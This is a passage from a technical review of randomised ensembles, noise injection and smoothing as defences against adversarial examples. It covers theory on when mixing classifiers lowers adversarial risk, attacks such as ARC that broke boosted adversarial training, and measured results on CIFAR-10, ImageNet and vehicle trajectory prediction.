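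### How much a mixture gains over its members

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues give an exact formula for the gain. They define the matching penny gap π for each input x with label y. It is the share of the mixture's models that an attacker can fool one at a time, each with its own perturbation, minus the largest share that one perturbation can fool together. For a mixture that draws its model h from a distribution μ,

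$$R_\epsilon(h_\mu)=\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\mu}\big[R_\epsilon(h)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\pi(x,y)\big].$$

The mixture's adversarial risk equals the average adversarial risk of its members minus the expected matching penny gap. For each input, the members' average error under attack is the share of them that the attacker can fool using a separate perturbation for each. The mixture's error under attack is the largest share that a single perturbation can fool. The matching penny gap is defined as the difference between these two shares, so averaging over inputs gives the formula.

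The gap is never negative, so a mixture is never worse than the average of its members. It beats its best member only if the expected gap is larger than the difference between the average risk and the best member's risk. A mixture of models of very unequal quality therefore needs a large gap just to match its best member.

The formula also covers noise injection, because each noise draw produces a shifted copy of the base classifier. In the earlier example, an attacker who knew the draw could cause an error 52% of the time, and one who did not could do so only 12% of the time, a gap of 40 percentage points. But some of the shifted copies make no errors within the attacker's reach of that input, so the best member has zero risk there, which is better than the mixture's 12%. The result might differ over many inputs, because no single shift would suit them all.

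Gnecco Heredia and colleagues construct a case in which choosing at random between straight boundaries gives a lower risk under attack than any single straight boundary. The data are four points in a plane, and the attacker can move each by a distance of up to 1. The point at (0, 1) has probability 1/2 and belongs to one class. The points at (−2.7, 1.1), (2.7, 1.1) and (0, −2) each have probability 1/6 and belong to the other. A straight boundary that protects the first point can protect only one of the other three, so its risk is at least 1/3. A boundary that leaves the first point unprotected has a risk of at least 1/2. The table shows the errors under attack for two mirror-image boundaries with a risk of 1/3 and for a random choice between them with equal probability.

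| Point | Probability | Boundary protecting the left point | Boundary protecting the right point | Fair draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy point | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Left point | 1/6 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Right point | 1/6 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Bottom point | 1/6 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Adversarial risk | | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/4 |

All of the draw's gain comes from the bottom point, because at the left and right points it only averages a success and a failure. Each boundary fails at the bottom point when used alone, but the perturbations that cross one lie in a different part of the attacker's range from those that cross the other. The gap at this point is 1/2, which contributes 1/12 to the expected gap, and 1/3 − 1/12 = 1/4.

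In an extreme example, the data consist of a single point, which the attacker can move anywhere within a circle of radius ε. Each model has a straight boundary that just touches the circle, so exactly one perturbation fools it, which is enough to give it an adversarial risk of 1. No two boundaries touch the circle at the same place. If the defender picks a model at random from all directions, any perturbation the attacker chooses has zero probability of fooling it, and the risk falls to 0. The example is artificial, since moving any one of the boundaries slightly outwards would have the same effect, but it shows that a mixture can be robust even when none of its models is.

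Randomising over several models can also bring no gain. If the models' decision boundaries are parallel, as with concentric circles, an input that crosses the further boundary has already crossed the nearer one. Any perturbation that fools the more robust of two models therefore fools the other as well, so the mixture is never more robust than its best member.

### When two models are worth mixing

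With only two models the formula becomes a rule that is easy to apply, which Dbouk and Shanbhag derive in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*. Let α be the probability of drawing model 1. Inputs fall into five groups. On a share s of them the attacker can fool either model but not both together, and on a share b one perturbation fools both. The attacker can fool only model 1 on a share a₁ and only model 2 on a share a₂. On the remaining inputs neither model fails. The adversarial risk of the mixture is

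$$R(\alpha)=s\,\max(\alpha,1-\alpha)+b+a_1\alpha+a_2(1-\alpha).$$

In the first term, the attacker targets whichever model is more likely to answer. This term bends at α = ½ and the rest of the formula is linear in α, so the lowest risk must be at ½ or at one of the ends, where a single model answers every query. If the two models have risks R₁ and R₂ on their own, an even mixture has a risk of (R₁ + R₂ − s)/2. This is lower than the better model's risk exactly when s exceeds the difference between R₁ and R₂.

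Suppose both models have a risk of 0.5, and on 20% of inputs the attacker can fool either model but not both at once. Choosing between the models with equal probability lowers the risk to 0.4. If the risks are 0.5 and 0.6 and the share of such inputs is only 5%, the same random choice gives a risk of 0.525, and the defender should always use the better model. No mixture can help if one model's risk is more than twice the other's, because the share cannot exceed the smaller risk and is therefore less than the gap between the two risks.

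Perturbations that transfer from one model to another reduce the gain from randomisation. If two models are vulnerable on the same half of the inputs but no single perturbation fools both on any input, s is 0.5 and choosing between them with equal probability gives a risk of 0.25. If one perturbation fools both on four-fifths of those inputs, s drops to 0.1 and the risk rises to 0.45, barely below the 0.5 of either model alone. Dbouk and Shanbhag regard transfer as the main practical obstacle, since perturbations made for one neural network often fool others.

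### The rise and failure of boosted adversarial training

Pinot and colleagues based a defence called boosted adversarial training on their theorem. They trained one network by adversarial training, used it to produce perturbed images, and then trained a second network on those images in the ordinary way. At test time they used the first network for 80% of queries and the second for 20%, proportions they chose by trial.

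On CIFAR-10, at an L-infinity radius of 8/255, Pinot and colleagues reported an accuracy under attack of 0.55 for their randomised classifier, against 0.42 for the adversarially trained network alone. Its clean accuracy was slightly lower, at 0.80 against 0.83. The advantage under attack was larger at an L2 radius of 0.8, with accuracies of 0.53 and 0.35. Because of the earlier failures, they used an attack that averaged over the random draw. With only two networks, they could calculate this average exactly instead of estimating it from samples.

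The attack was nevertheless unsuitable, as Dbouk and Shanbhag show for straight boundaries in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*. The gradient of the average loss is a weighted sum of the directions that lead to the separate boundaries, so following it amounts to attacking a compromise classifier that may not be in the ensemble. Suppose two boundaries at right angles each lie 0.9 from the input, and the attacker can move it by up to 1. Moving straight towards either boundary fools one of the two models, so the true error under attack is 50%. The averaging attack moves halfway between the two directions, which brings the input only 0.71 closer to each boundary and fools neither model, so it gives an error of 0%.

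The attack increases the average loss, but the ensemble's accuracy depends on how many models give the wrong answer. A more thorough search does not fix this. When Dbouk and Shanbhag gave the attack ten random starting points, the measured accuracy of one ensemble rose slightly, from 61.10% to 62.95%, because a perturbation with a higher average loss had fooled fewer models.

Dbouk and Shanbhag's own attack, ARC, targets the models one at a time, starting with the one the ensemble is most likely to use. For each model, it estimates the nearest boundary and adjusts the perturbation to cross it, keeping the adjustment only if the ensemble's expected accuracy does not rise. Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that, with two classes and straight boundaries, ARC always finds a successful perturbation if one exists, provided every model classifies the clean input correctly. They also prove that the averaging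 attack has no such guarantee.

Dbouk and Shanbhag then rebuilt the defence with five network designs on CIFAR-10. With the small network ResNet-20 at an L-infinity radius of 8/255, the ensemble's accuracy was 61.1% under the averaging attack and 40.7% under ARC. Standard adversarial training alone reached 45.7%. The ensemble also scored below adversarial training with the other four designs, under both the L-infinity and L2 norms, and on three further datasets including ImageNet. These comparisons used PGD against the single network and ARC against the ensemble. When they used ARC throughout and varied the probability of choosing each network, accuracy was still highest when the adversarially trained network answered every query.

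The two-model rule shows what went wrong. Dbouk and Shanbhag point out that the ordinarily trained network has an adversarial risk of 1, so the two networks' risks were very unequal. The ensemble could not have achieved the original figure of 0.55. On the 42% of images where the adversarially trained network withstood attack, the attacker could fool the other network and cause an error 20% of the time. On the remaining 58%, the attacker could fool the adversarially trained network and cause an error at least 80% of the time. The ensemble's accuracy could therefore be at most 0.42 × 0.8 + 0.58 × 0.2, or about 0.45.

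Making the models differ more does not guarantee robustness either. Dbouk and Shanbhag took three networks that other researchers had trained to have different weaknesses. Each classified about 87% of images correctly under perturbations made for the other two, and almost none under perturbations made for itself. If no perturbation could fool more than one network, picking one of the three at random with equal probability would give the right answer about two-thirds of the time under attack. The averaging attack reduced accuracy to 43.4%, and ARC reduced it to 14.9%. Perturbations made for one network rarely fooled the others, but attacks that targeted the networks together found perturbations that fooled several at once.

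### BARRE

Dbouk and Shanbhag then designed BARRE, a method for training randomised ensembles. It starts with one adversarially trained network. Each new network begins as a copy of the previous one and trains on perturbations aimed at the whole ensemble, including the new network. Starting from a robust copy and training it on adversarial perturbations keeps the new network's own risk low, and using perturbations that already work against the other networks makes shared weaknesses rarer. The method periodically recalculates the best probability of selecting each network.

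The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity radius of 8/255, all measured with ARC. The ensembles have five networks, or four for ResNet-18. In the middle column, the networks are adversarially trained separately from different random starting points, with no other attempt to make them differ.

| Network design | One adversarially trained network | Random draw from separately trained networks | Random draw from BARRE networks |
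|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 41.99% | 45.77% | 47.35% |
| MobileNetV1 | 46.22% | 49.57% | 49.91% |
| ResNet-18 | 48.72% | 51.43% | 52.13% |

BARRE raises accuracy under attack by 3.4 to 5.4 percentage points over a single network of the same design, and accuracy on clean images by 0.5 to 3.1 points. Drawing at random among separately trained networks is enough to get most of the gain under attack. These networks should have nearly equal risks, so even a small matching penny gap produces a gain. These results are the best experimental support for the idea that unpredictability helps, although an attack stronger than ARC could reduce the figures.

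The gains are small compared with what the theory allows. Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that a randomised ensemble's risk cannot be lower than the smallest value of Rₖ/k, where Rₖ is the k-th lowest risk among its models. Four models that each had a risk of about 51%, the same as the single ResNet-18, could in principle reach 13% if no perturbation fooled more than one of them. BARRE reached 48%, so its networks must still share most of their weaknesses.

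An ordinary ensemble, which adds up its members' scores, reaches about the same accuracy without a random draw. Dbouk and Shanbhag compared BARRE with MRBoost, a method for training such ensembles. With four ResNet-18 networks, MRBoost reached 52.15% accuracy under attack and BARRE reached 52.13%, and the results for the other two designs were equally close. The MRBoost ensemble runs all four networks on every query, while a randomised ensemble runs only one, needing a quarter of the computation. A randomised ensemble also can't have a higher adversarial risk than its worst member, whereas an ensemble that adds up scores can.

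## The case that a fixed classifier can do as well

MRBoost matched BARRE's accuracy without a random draw, so a fixed combination of models can sometimes replace a random choice among them. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that this is always possible for problems with two classes. They show how to turn any randomised classifier into a fixed one whose adversarial risk is no higher.

### The threshold theorem

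Suppose a randomised classifier labels each input x as "cat" or "dog", and let p(x) be the probability that it answers "dog". A threshold rule turns this into a fixed classifier by answering "dog" if p(x) is greater than a threshold α and "cat" otherwise.

Picking α uniformly at random between 0 and 1 reproduces the original randomised classifier. If p(x) is 0.3, for example, 30% of thresholds lie below it, so the output is "dog" 30% of the time. The randomised classifier is therefore a mixture of fixed rules, and the next step is to compare the mixture with the individual rules under attack.

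Take a picture of a cat for which the attacker can raise p to 0.3 but no further. The randomised classifier then errs 30% of the time. The same perturbation fools every rule with a threshold below 0.3, and nothing fools the others, so the attacker can fool 30% of the rules. For a picture of a dog, the attacker lowers p instead, say to 0.4. The randomised classifier errs 60% of the time, and the attacker can fool the rules with thresholds of 0.4 or more, which again make up 60%. Averaging over all inputs gives

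$$R_\epsilon(h)\;\ge\;\int_0^1 R_\epsilon(h^\alpha)\,d\alpha\;\ge\;\inf_{\alpha}R_\epsilon(h^\alpha),$$

where h is the randomised classifier and h^α is the rule with threshold α. The middle term is the average risk of the threshold rules. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues show that it equals the randomised classifier's risk whenever p is continuous or takes finitely many values, which covers randomised ensembles and Gaussian noise injection. The rules cannot all be worse than their own average, so at least one of them does no worse than the randomised classifier.

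The proof works because an attacker would gain nothing from knowing the threshold. The perturbation that moves p furthest in the wrong direction fools every threshold rule that can be fooled. Like classifiers with parallel boundaries, the threshold rules therefore have no matching penny gap.

If the cat and the dog above are the only two inputs and are equally likely, the rules perform as follows.

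| Threshold α | Share of thresholds | Cat under attack | Dog under attack | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 30% | wrong | right | 50% |
| From 0.3 to just below 0.4 | 10% | right | right | 0% |
| 0.4 and above | 60% | right | wrong | 50% |
| Random threshold (the original classifier) | | wrong 30% of the time | wrong 60% of the time | 45% |

A threshold of 0.35 removes every error, but a threshold of one half, a simple majority vote, has a risk of 50% and does worse than the randomised classifier.

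### Weighted votes and smoothed classifiers

For a randomised ensemble, p(x) is the total probability of drawing a model that outputs "dog". The threshold rule returns "dog" if p(x) exceeds α, so it is a weighted vote with an adjustable threshold. With M equally likely models there are M different rules, ranging from "dog" if any model outputs it to "dog" only if all of them do. In the earlier example with one pocket of errors on each side of the input, a fair draw between the two models had a worst error of 50%. The unanimous rule has a worst error of 0%, because no position lies in both pockets.

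For noise injection, p(x) is the share of noisy copies that the base classifier labels "dog". The threshold rule is then a smoothed classifier with threshold α instead of one half. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues conclude that randomised smoothing is at least as robust as noise injection, but their theorem supports this only if the defender can choose the threshold. It does not rule out that noise injection is more robust than the standard smoothed classifier of Cohen and colleagues, whose threshold is fixed at one half.

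The theorem also deals with one radius at a time, and the best threshold can change with the radius. Suppose a stronger attacker could raise p to 0.9 for the cat and lower it to 0.05 for the dog. The randomised classifier's risk would be 92.5%. Only thresholds below 0.05 or from 0.9 upwards would do better, with a risk of 50%, but they do worse than the randomised classifier at the smaller radius. So although some threshold rule matches the randomised classifier's accuracy at each perturbation size, there may be no single rule that matches it at every size.

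### One draw against a vote

A single draw and a majority vote can differ greatly in accuracy even when they use the same models or the same noise. If 70% of draws give the right answer on a perturbed picture, one draw is right 70% of the time, while a vote over 101 independent draws is right more than 99.99% of the time. If only 40% of draws are right, one draw is still right 40% of the time, but the vote is right only about 2% of the time. Voting makes the more common answer even more likely, so a single draw is the better choice when most draws are wrong.

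Whether the vote or the randomised classifier does better depends on the mix of pictures. If the randomised classifier is right on 70% of draws for some pictures and 40% for the rest, the vote does better when the first group makes up more than about 56% of the pictures. Average accuracy alone is not enough to predict whether voting helps. If a randomised classifier with 55% accuracy under attack is right on 55% of draws for every picture, a vote of 101 draws would reach about 84%. If it is always right on 55% of the pictures and always wrong on the rest, voting would change nothing.

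The theorem still guarantees a threshold rule that matches the single draw, but the rule may be of little use. Suppose that cats and dogs are equally common and that only 40% of draws are right on every attacked picture. A majority vote is nearly always wrong. A rule with a very low threshold for "dog" gets every dog right and every cat wrong, so its accuracy on attacked pictures is 50%, no better than always answering "dog". Something similar happens in the example from *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, where a fair draw between two classifiers had a risk of ¾. Returning B when either classifier does has a risk of 1. Returning B only when both do has a risk of ½, but it means returning A whatever the input. The two risks average ¾, as the theorem requires.

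### Why mixing can still beat every model in a set

The gains from mixing described earlier are relative to a limited set of models, and the best threshold rule may lie outside that set. In the example with four points in a plane, no straight boundary had a risk below 1/3, and a fair draw between two straight boundaries had a risk of 1/4. A fixed rule built from the same two boundaries has a risk of 0. It assigns an input to the heavy point's class only if both boundaries do. Both boundaries classify the heavy point correctly under every allowed perturbation, so the rule does too. The rule is also correct for the left and right points, because each has one boundary that always classifies it correctly. No single perturbation moves the bottom point across both boundaries, so the rule is correct there as well. The region the rule assigns to the heavy point's class is a wedge, which no single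 straight boundary can produce.

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues turn this into a condition under which mixing adds nothing. Describe each two-class classifier by its "dog" region, the set of inputs to which it gives that label. Suppose that whenever two regions belong to the available set, their union and their intersection do as well. A random draw from finitely many of these classifiers then has no lower risk than the best achievable with a single one. The reason is that every weighted vote is a combination of unions and intersections. With three models A, B and C and a quota of two votes, for example, the vote returns "dog" on the region

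$$(A\cap B)\cup(A\cap C)\cup(B\cap C).$$

If the set of classifiers contains every such vote over its members, then by the threshold theorem at least one of these votes is as good as the random draw. The set of all possible classifiers meets this condition. The set of classifiers with straight boundaries does not, and the set of neural networks of a fixed size generally does not either, because it may take a larger network to represent a vote over several networks.

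Pinot and colleagues claim that a randomised classifier can outperform any deterministic one. Their attacker incurs a penalty for moving an input, which breaks the equality in the proof above. Suppose the penalty is 0.1 and a perturbation raises the probability of error from 0 to 0.05. Attacking the randomised classifier is not worthwhile, because the expected gain of 0.05 is smaller than the penalty. Against a fixed classifier with a threshold below 0.05, the same perturbation is certain to cause an error, and the attacker gains 0.9 after the penalty. Hiding the threshold therefore discourages attacks that would otherwise be worthwhile, but it does not deter an attacker who can move inputs without a penalty.

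A fixed vote over models or noisy copies also needs more computation than a single draw. For a defender with limited computation per query, a random draw may be the best option. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues leave open how much more complex the threshold rule has to be than the models it combines.

### Votes over draws chosen in advance

A defender can build a fixed classifier without computing p(x) exactly. Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Adversarial Loss*, make a random defence deterministic by storing t random draws and taking a majority vote over the same draws for every query. They prove that the resulting classifier stays robust even against an attacker who knows the stored draws.

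The proof starts with one perturbed input on which the randomised classifier errs with a probability below ½ − η, where η is a safety margin. The chance that most of the t stored draws are wrong on that input shrinks exponentially as t grows. The vote has to be right for every perturbation available to the attacker, so the chances of failure add up over all of them. Because each chance shrinks exponentially, t needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of perturbations. Ahmadi and colleagues use

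$$t=\frac{100}{\eta^2}\,\log\frac{|\mathcal A|}{\delta},$$

where |𝒜| is the number of perturbations and δ is a small allowance for bad luck. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of draws, the vote's adversarial risk is at most δ plus the share of inputs on which the randomised classifier's error under attack is ½ − η or more.

If the randomised classifier has adversarial risk r, that share is at most 2r/(1 − 2η), so the vote's risk can be about twice the original. With r = 10% and η = 0.1, the bound is 25% plus δ. With r = 50%, close to what the best randomised ensembles achieved on CIFAR-10, the bound exceeds 100% and so guarantees nothing. The doubling is a worst case that occurs if the randomised classifier's errors are concentrated on inputs it gets wrong about half the time, because the vote may then get all of them wrong.

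The required number of draws is also large. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, and an L-infinity budget of 8/255 allows up to 17 settings for each, so the logarithm of the number of perturbations is about 8,700. With η = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives about 87 million draws. A sharper standard inequality reduces this to about 440,000, still far too many for ordinary use. The theorem shows that fixing the draws need not destroy robustness, but it does not show that a small fixed vote is safe.

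Ahmadi and colleagues also tested the idea on a defence that gives a network new random filters in its first layer for every query. They trained 11 networks on CIFAR-10, each with its own fixed random filters, and took a majority vote. They compared this with a vote over 30 fresh draws from the original defence.

| Test, L-infinity radius 8/255 | Vote over 11 networks with fixed filters | Vote over 30 fresh draws |
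|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 86.03% | 85.80% |
| One-step gradient attack | 66.00% | 64.52% |
| PGD | 63.02% | 62.49% |
| AutoAttack | 66.96% | 65.91% |

The fixed version did slightly better throughout, so renewing the filters at every query brought no measurable benefit. However, the fixed version consists of 11 separately trained networks, which may explain its small lead. The attacks look weak. AutoAttack is a set of several attacks and normally finds more errors than PGD alone, yet both versions scored higher against AutoAttack than against PGD. Both scored far above the 48.72% that Dbouk and Shanbhag measured for an adversarially trained network of the same design. The true accuracies are probably lower, and a better attack might not lower them equally.

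### Three or more classes

The threshold theorem does not hold with more than two classes. An attacker can shift probability from the right class to different wrong ones, and a perturbation that works against one fixed rule may not work against another. García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim constructed a three-class problem in which every fixed classifier does worse than a randomised one. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023) independently found the same example in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification*.

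Three equally likely points, each from a different class, lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle with side length 1. If the attacker's L2 radius is at least 0.5 but below about 0.577, the attacker can move any two of the points to a common position, but not all three. A fixed classifier gives only one answer at each common position, so it fails on at least one point in every pair. It can therefore protect at most one of the three points, and its risk is at least 2/3.

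A randomised classifier can answer "1" or "2" with equal probability at any position the attacker can reach from both points, and do the same for the other pairs. Every point then gets the right answer at least half the time, so the risk is 1/2. No classifier can do better, because the probabilities of the two right answers at a shared position add up to at most 1.

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues build this randomised classifier from six fixed ones, one for each order of priority among the classes. Where two points can be perturbed to the same position, each fixed classifier predicts whichever of their classes comes first in its order. All six label the clean points correctly, but each has an adversarial risk of 2/3. At any point, the attacker can fool four of the six if each can be given a different perturbation, but only three if all must be given the same one, so the matching penny gap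 is 4/6 − 3/6 = 1/6. This example does not contradict the result of Ahmadi and colleagues, whose guarantee is empty when the randomised classifier errs half the time on every input.

The advantage of randomising depends on the attack radius and the points' probabilities. Once the radius reaches 0.577, the attacker can bring all three points together, and the lowest possible risk is 2/3 with or without randomising. Dai and colleagues' analysis also implies that randomising helps only if each point has a probability below one half. With probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, always returning the most common class has a risk of 0.4, and no randomised classifier improves on it.

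### Which data give randomising an advantage

In *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) ask for which finite datasets a fixed classifier can do as well as a randomised one. They allow any classifier of either kind, so that an advantage cannot come from a limited choice of models. Two points conflict if they belong to different classes and the attacker can move both to the same position. A conflict graph has a line between every conflicting pair.

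Two points conflict if they belong to different classes and an attacker can move both to the same position. A fixed classifier can protect a set of points only if no two of them conflict. A randomised classifier can protect points partially, by giving each a probability of being classified correctly under attack. If an attacker can move a group of points from different classes to the same position, their probabilities can add up to at most 1. The advantage of randomising is the best total protection a randomised classifier can achieve under these limits minus the best a fixed one can, with each point weighted by how common it is.

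Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that there can be an advantage only if the data contain at least one of two structures:

- a group of points that all conflict with one another but that the attacker cannot bring to a single position, as in the triangle
- an odd ring, meaning five, seven or another odd number of points that each conflict only with their two neighbours, or the reverse pattern, in which each point conflicts with all the others except its neighbours

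If either structure is present, some weighting of the points gives randomising an advantage, but the actual weighting may not give one. Under the L-infinity norm, only rings and their reverses matter, because the attacker's range around each point is a box, and if every two boxes in a group overlap, all of them share a common position.

The same result explains why the two-class case is different. With only cats and dogs, every conflict is between a cat and a dog, so the points around a ring must alternate between the classes. This is impossible if the ring has an odd number of points. Three points cannot all conflict with one another either, since two of them would belong to the same class.

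In a ring of five equally likely points, a fixed classifier can protect at most two, for a risk of 3/5, while a randomised one can protect each point half the time, for a risk of 1/2. This advantage of 1/10 can be much larger with more classes. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues place K equally likely points, one per class, at equal distances from one another in K-dimensional space. The L2 perturbation radius is just large enough for any two points to be moved to the same place, but not any three. A fixed classifier can protect only one point, while a randomised one can protect each point half the time, so the advantage is ½ − 1/K. With ten classes, randomising reduces the risk from 90% to 50%. Other constructions bring the advantage arbitrarily close to ½ under the L-infinity norm too, with far fewer classes than points.

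### Whether real images have these structures

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues report no experiments, and the best evidence on real images comes from Dai and colleagues. They looked for conflicts among the training images of CIFAR-10 and of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, for an attacker limited in the L2 norm. From these they calculated a lower limit on the risk of any classifier, including randomised ones, and an upper limit on the risk of the best fixed classifier. At small radii the two limits were nearly equal, so randomising could reduce the risk only slightly. The limits diverged sharply only from a radius of about 3 for MNIST and 4.5 for CIFAR-10, and the usual L2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5. Beyond those radii the upper limit becomes loose, so the gap is not evidence that randomising helps.

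García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues (2024) write in *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds in Multiclass Classification* that randomised classifiers are typically unavoidable in the theory of many-class problems. Their reason is mathematical convenience, since averaging two fixed classifiers does not produce a fixed classifier. This does not show that real images need randomising, but the convenience can matter for computation. For a finite dataset, linear programming finds the best randomised classifier, whereas finding the best fixed one is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves it efficiently in every case.

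On these training sets, a fixed classifier can achieve zero risk at radii where actual models often fail, because images from different classes are too far apart for their perturbations to overlap. Dai and colleagues cite the best certified CIFAR-10 model of the time, which had an error of 60% at an L2 radius of 1.0 and 80% at 2.0. But a classifier with zero risk could simply memorise the training images, and the calculation of the lowest possible risk doesn't show how to find one that also works on new images.

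## Measured accuracy of smoothed and unsmoothed models as attacks grow

We cannot tell from theory whether smoothing makes a real model more stable, because that depends on the shape of the model's errors. The direct test is to attack models with and without smoothing at several perturbation sizes. Studies that do this differ in whether the model was trained on noise and whether the attacker targeted the smoothed model or only its base model, and both differences strongly affect the result.

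### Predicting a vehicle's path

The trajectory study by Schumann and colleagues has an unusually full set of curves. It uses L-GAP, a dataset from a driving simulator in which a car turns left across oncoming traffic, and rounD, a dataset of traffic at German roundabouts. The attacker drives the car whose path the model has to predict. PGD alters that car's past control inputs, such as its acceleration, to increase the average distance between its predicted and actual positions. Constraints keep the motion physically possible and limit the perturbation to 0.25, 0.5 or 1 metre.

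Each smoothed prediction averages the outputs for 20 noisy copies of the car's recent movements. Schumann and colleagues added the noise to either the recorded positions or the control inputs. In most tests, they added it only at prediction time, to models trained without it. On rounD, they also trained models on noisy inputs. The table gives average errors in metres for two models, ADAPT and Trajectron++, with σ = 0.25 metres.

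| Model and dataset | Smoothing | No attack | 0.25 m limit | 0.5 m limit | 1 m limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT, L-GAP | None | 1.169 | 1.867 | 2.262 | 2.952 |
| ADAPT, L-GAP | Control noise at use | 1.164 | 1.509 | 1.558 | 1.428 |
| Trajectron++, L-GAP | None | 0.473 | 0.663 | 0.844 | 2.057 |
| Trajectron++, L-GAP | Position noise at use | 0.471 | 0.637 | 0.833 | 2.020 |
| Trajectron++, rounD | None | 0.116 | 4.989 | 5.562 | 6.335 |
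| Trajectron++, rounD | Position noise at use | 0.341 | 1.405 | 1.610 | 2.708 |
| Trajectron++, rounD | Control noise at use | 0.533 | 2.822 | 3.025 | 4.880 |
| Trajectron++, rounD | Control noise in training and at use | 0.376 | 0.487 | 0.538 | 1.104 |

ADAPT on L-GAP best fits the claim of graceful degradation. Raising the attack limit from 0.25 to 1 metre increases its error by 1.085 metres without smoothing but reduces it by 0.081 metres with smoothing, and smoothing does not make the model less accurate on clean inputs. Trajectron++ on rounD gains the most from smoothing. The smallest attack raises the unsmoothed model's error from 0.116 to 4.989 metres, a factor of 43, while the version with noise added during both training and use has an error of 0.487 metres under the same limit. On clean inputs, that version's error is about three times the unsmoothed model's.

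Smoothing clearly fails in some of the same study's tests. On L-GAP, smoothing with position noise reduces the error of Trajectron++ by less than 4 centimetres at every limit, and the error curve keeps its shape. On rounD, heavy control noise (σ = 1 metre), added only when the model is used, raises the error of Trajectron++ to 10.604 metres at the smallest limit, more than double the error without smoothing. When the model was also trained on that noise, the error was 0.892 metres.

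Some of the flatness probably comes from weaknesses in the attack. An attacker with a limit of 1 metre can use any perturbation that fits within 0.5 metres, so a perfect attack never does worse with a larger limit. Yet ADAPT's smoothed error on L-GAP falls from 1.558 to 1.428 metres when the limit rises from 0.5 to 1 metre. With heavy position noise, it falls from 6.576 metres without an attack to 5.716 metres under the largest one, so the attack improved the predictions. Schumann and colleagues do not state whether PGD targeted the smoothed predictor. These results suggest that it targeted the base model, in which case the smoothed errors understate the worst-case error.

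### Smoothed image classifiers under white-box attack

For image classifiers, researchers started designing attacks against the smoothed model itself in 2019. Cohen and colleagues took 20 steps and averaged the gradient over 1,000 noisy copies of the image at each step. Salman and colleagues used a stronger attack, which lowers the average score of the correct class. They tested it on Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 models, also with 20 steps but at most 128 copies per step. The base networks had trained on noisy images, and the smoothed classifiers classified each image by a vote over 100,000 noisy copies.

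Certificates give a lower bound on the accuracy of these models under attack. When Salman and colleagues attacked them, their accuracy was below the certified accuracy of the team's own adversarially trained models, which gives an upper bound. Accuracy under attack was therefore between 61% and 73% at an L2 radius of 0.25, between 43% and 58% at 0.5, between 22% and 38% at 1.0, and between 7% and 18% at 2.0.

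These ranges show a steady decline. They also overstate how well any single model would do, because each point uses the best of four noise levels at that radius, and a defender has to choose a noise level before knowing the size of the attack. Salman and colleagues were testing their attack and their training method, and did not measure how fast the base networks would lose accuracy without the vote.

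*Smoothed Inference for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2019) used the vote as a practical defence for models that had already undergone adversarial training. The base classifier was ResNet-20, a small network, with random noise added to its weights. Up to 512 noisy versions voted on each image, some with noise in the input as well. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD reached 60.4%, 11.7 percentage points above the best earlier defence for that network. This gain cannot be attributed to the vote alone, because the comparison is with other researchers' models and the best-scoring version was also trained against a stronger attack.

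Gradient masking may also account for part of the figure. The researchers themselves liken the effect of the noise to masking, but in their tests, attacks that averaged over several draws of the noise were no stronger for the same amount of computation. The defence also held up against perturbations made for a separately trained network, which they took as evidence against masking. Still, boosted adversarial training scored about as well with the same network design until a better attack cut its accuracy by a third.

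### Averaging over shifted copies

A later defence averages without randomness and needs no retraining. In *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles*, Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) shift a picture by every whole number of pixels up to d in each direction, which gives 49 copies for d = 3. The first part of the network turns each copy into a grid of internal values. The defence shifts these grids back into alignment, averages them and passes the average to the rest of the network.

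On ImageNet, the defence made ViT-Small's accuracy fall much more slowly as attacks grew. Without it, accuracy was 48.1% at an L-infinity radius of 1/255 and about 4% at 4/255. The 4% figure is inferred from the share of lost accuracy that Lao and colleagues say they recovered. With the defence, using 49 shifts, accuracy was 62.1% at 1/255, 42.5% at 4/255 and 25.8% at 8/255. Clean accuracy rose from 74.9% to 75.2%. These attacks appear to have targeted the undefended network.

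Lao and colleagues tested the defence against an attacker who knew about it, using an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a radius of 8/255. Under 100 steps of PGD, the undefended network was 46.4% accurate. The defence raised accuracy to 55.2% when PGD targeted the undefended network and to 52.4% when PGD used the gradients from all the shifted copies, a gain about a third smaller.

Even the lower figure is too high. The best combination of attacks that targeted the defence left an accuracy of 51.0%, but AutoAttack left only 49.8% without targeting it. The undefended network scored 44.1% under AutoAttack, so the gain is at most 5.7 points. Lao and colleagues do not report a version of AutoAttack that targets the defence. They point out that targeting it takes eight times as long and raises memory use for a single ImageNet picture from 0.35 to 10.6 gigabytes. These demands make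 attacks harder to run but do not remove the network's errors.

Their measurements also help to explain why averaging has a limited effect. Averaging offers little protection if an attacker can find perturbations that push all the copies the same way. If a perturbation affected all 49 copies independently, averaging would shrink its effect to a seventh. Under an attack that targeted the defence, the average correlation between its effects on different copies was about 0.36 in the last layer of ViT-Small. If those effects were equal in size, averaging would reduce them only to about 61%.

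A weak attack can also make a model's accuracy curve look flat. With the defence, an MLP-Mixer network had 74.1%, 74.0% and 74.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 as a one-step gradient attack grew from 2/255 to 4/255 and 8/255. Under PGD at the same sizes, the same network's accuracy fell from 73.3% to 72.3% and then 65.4%.

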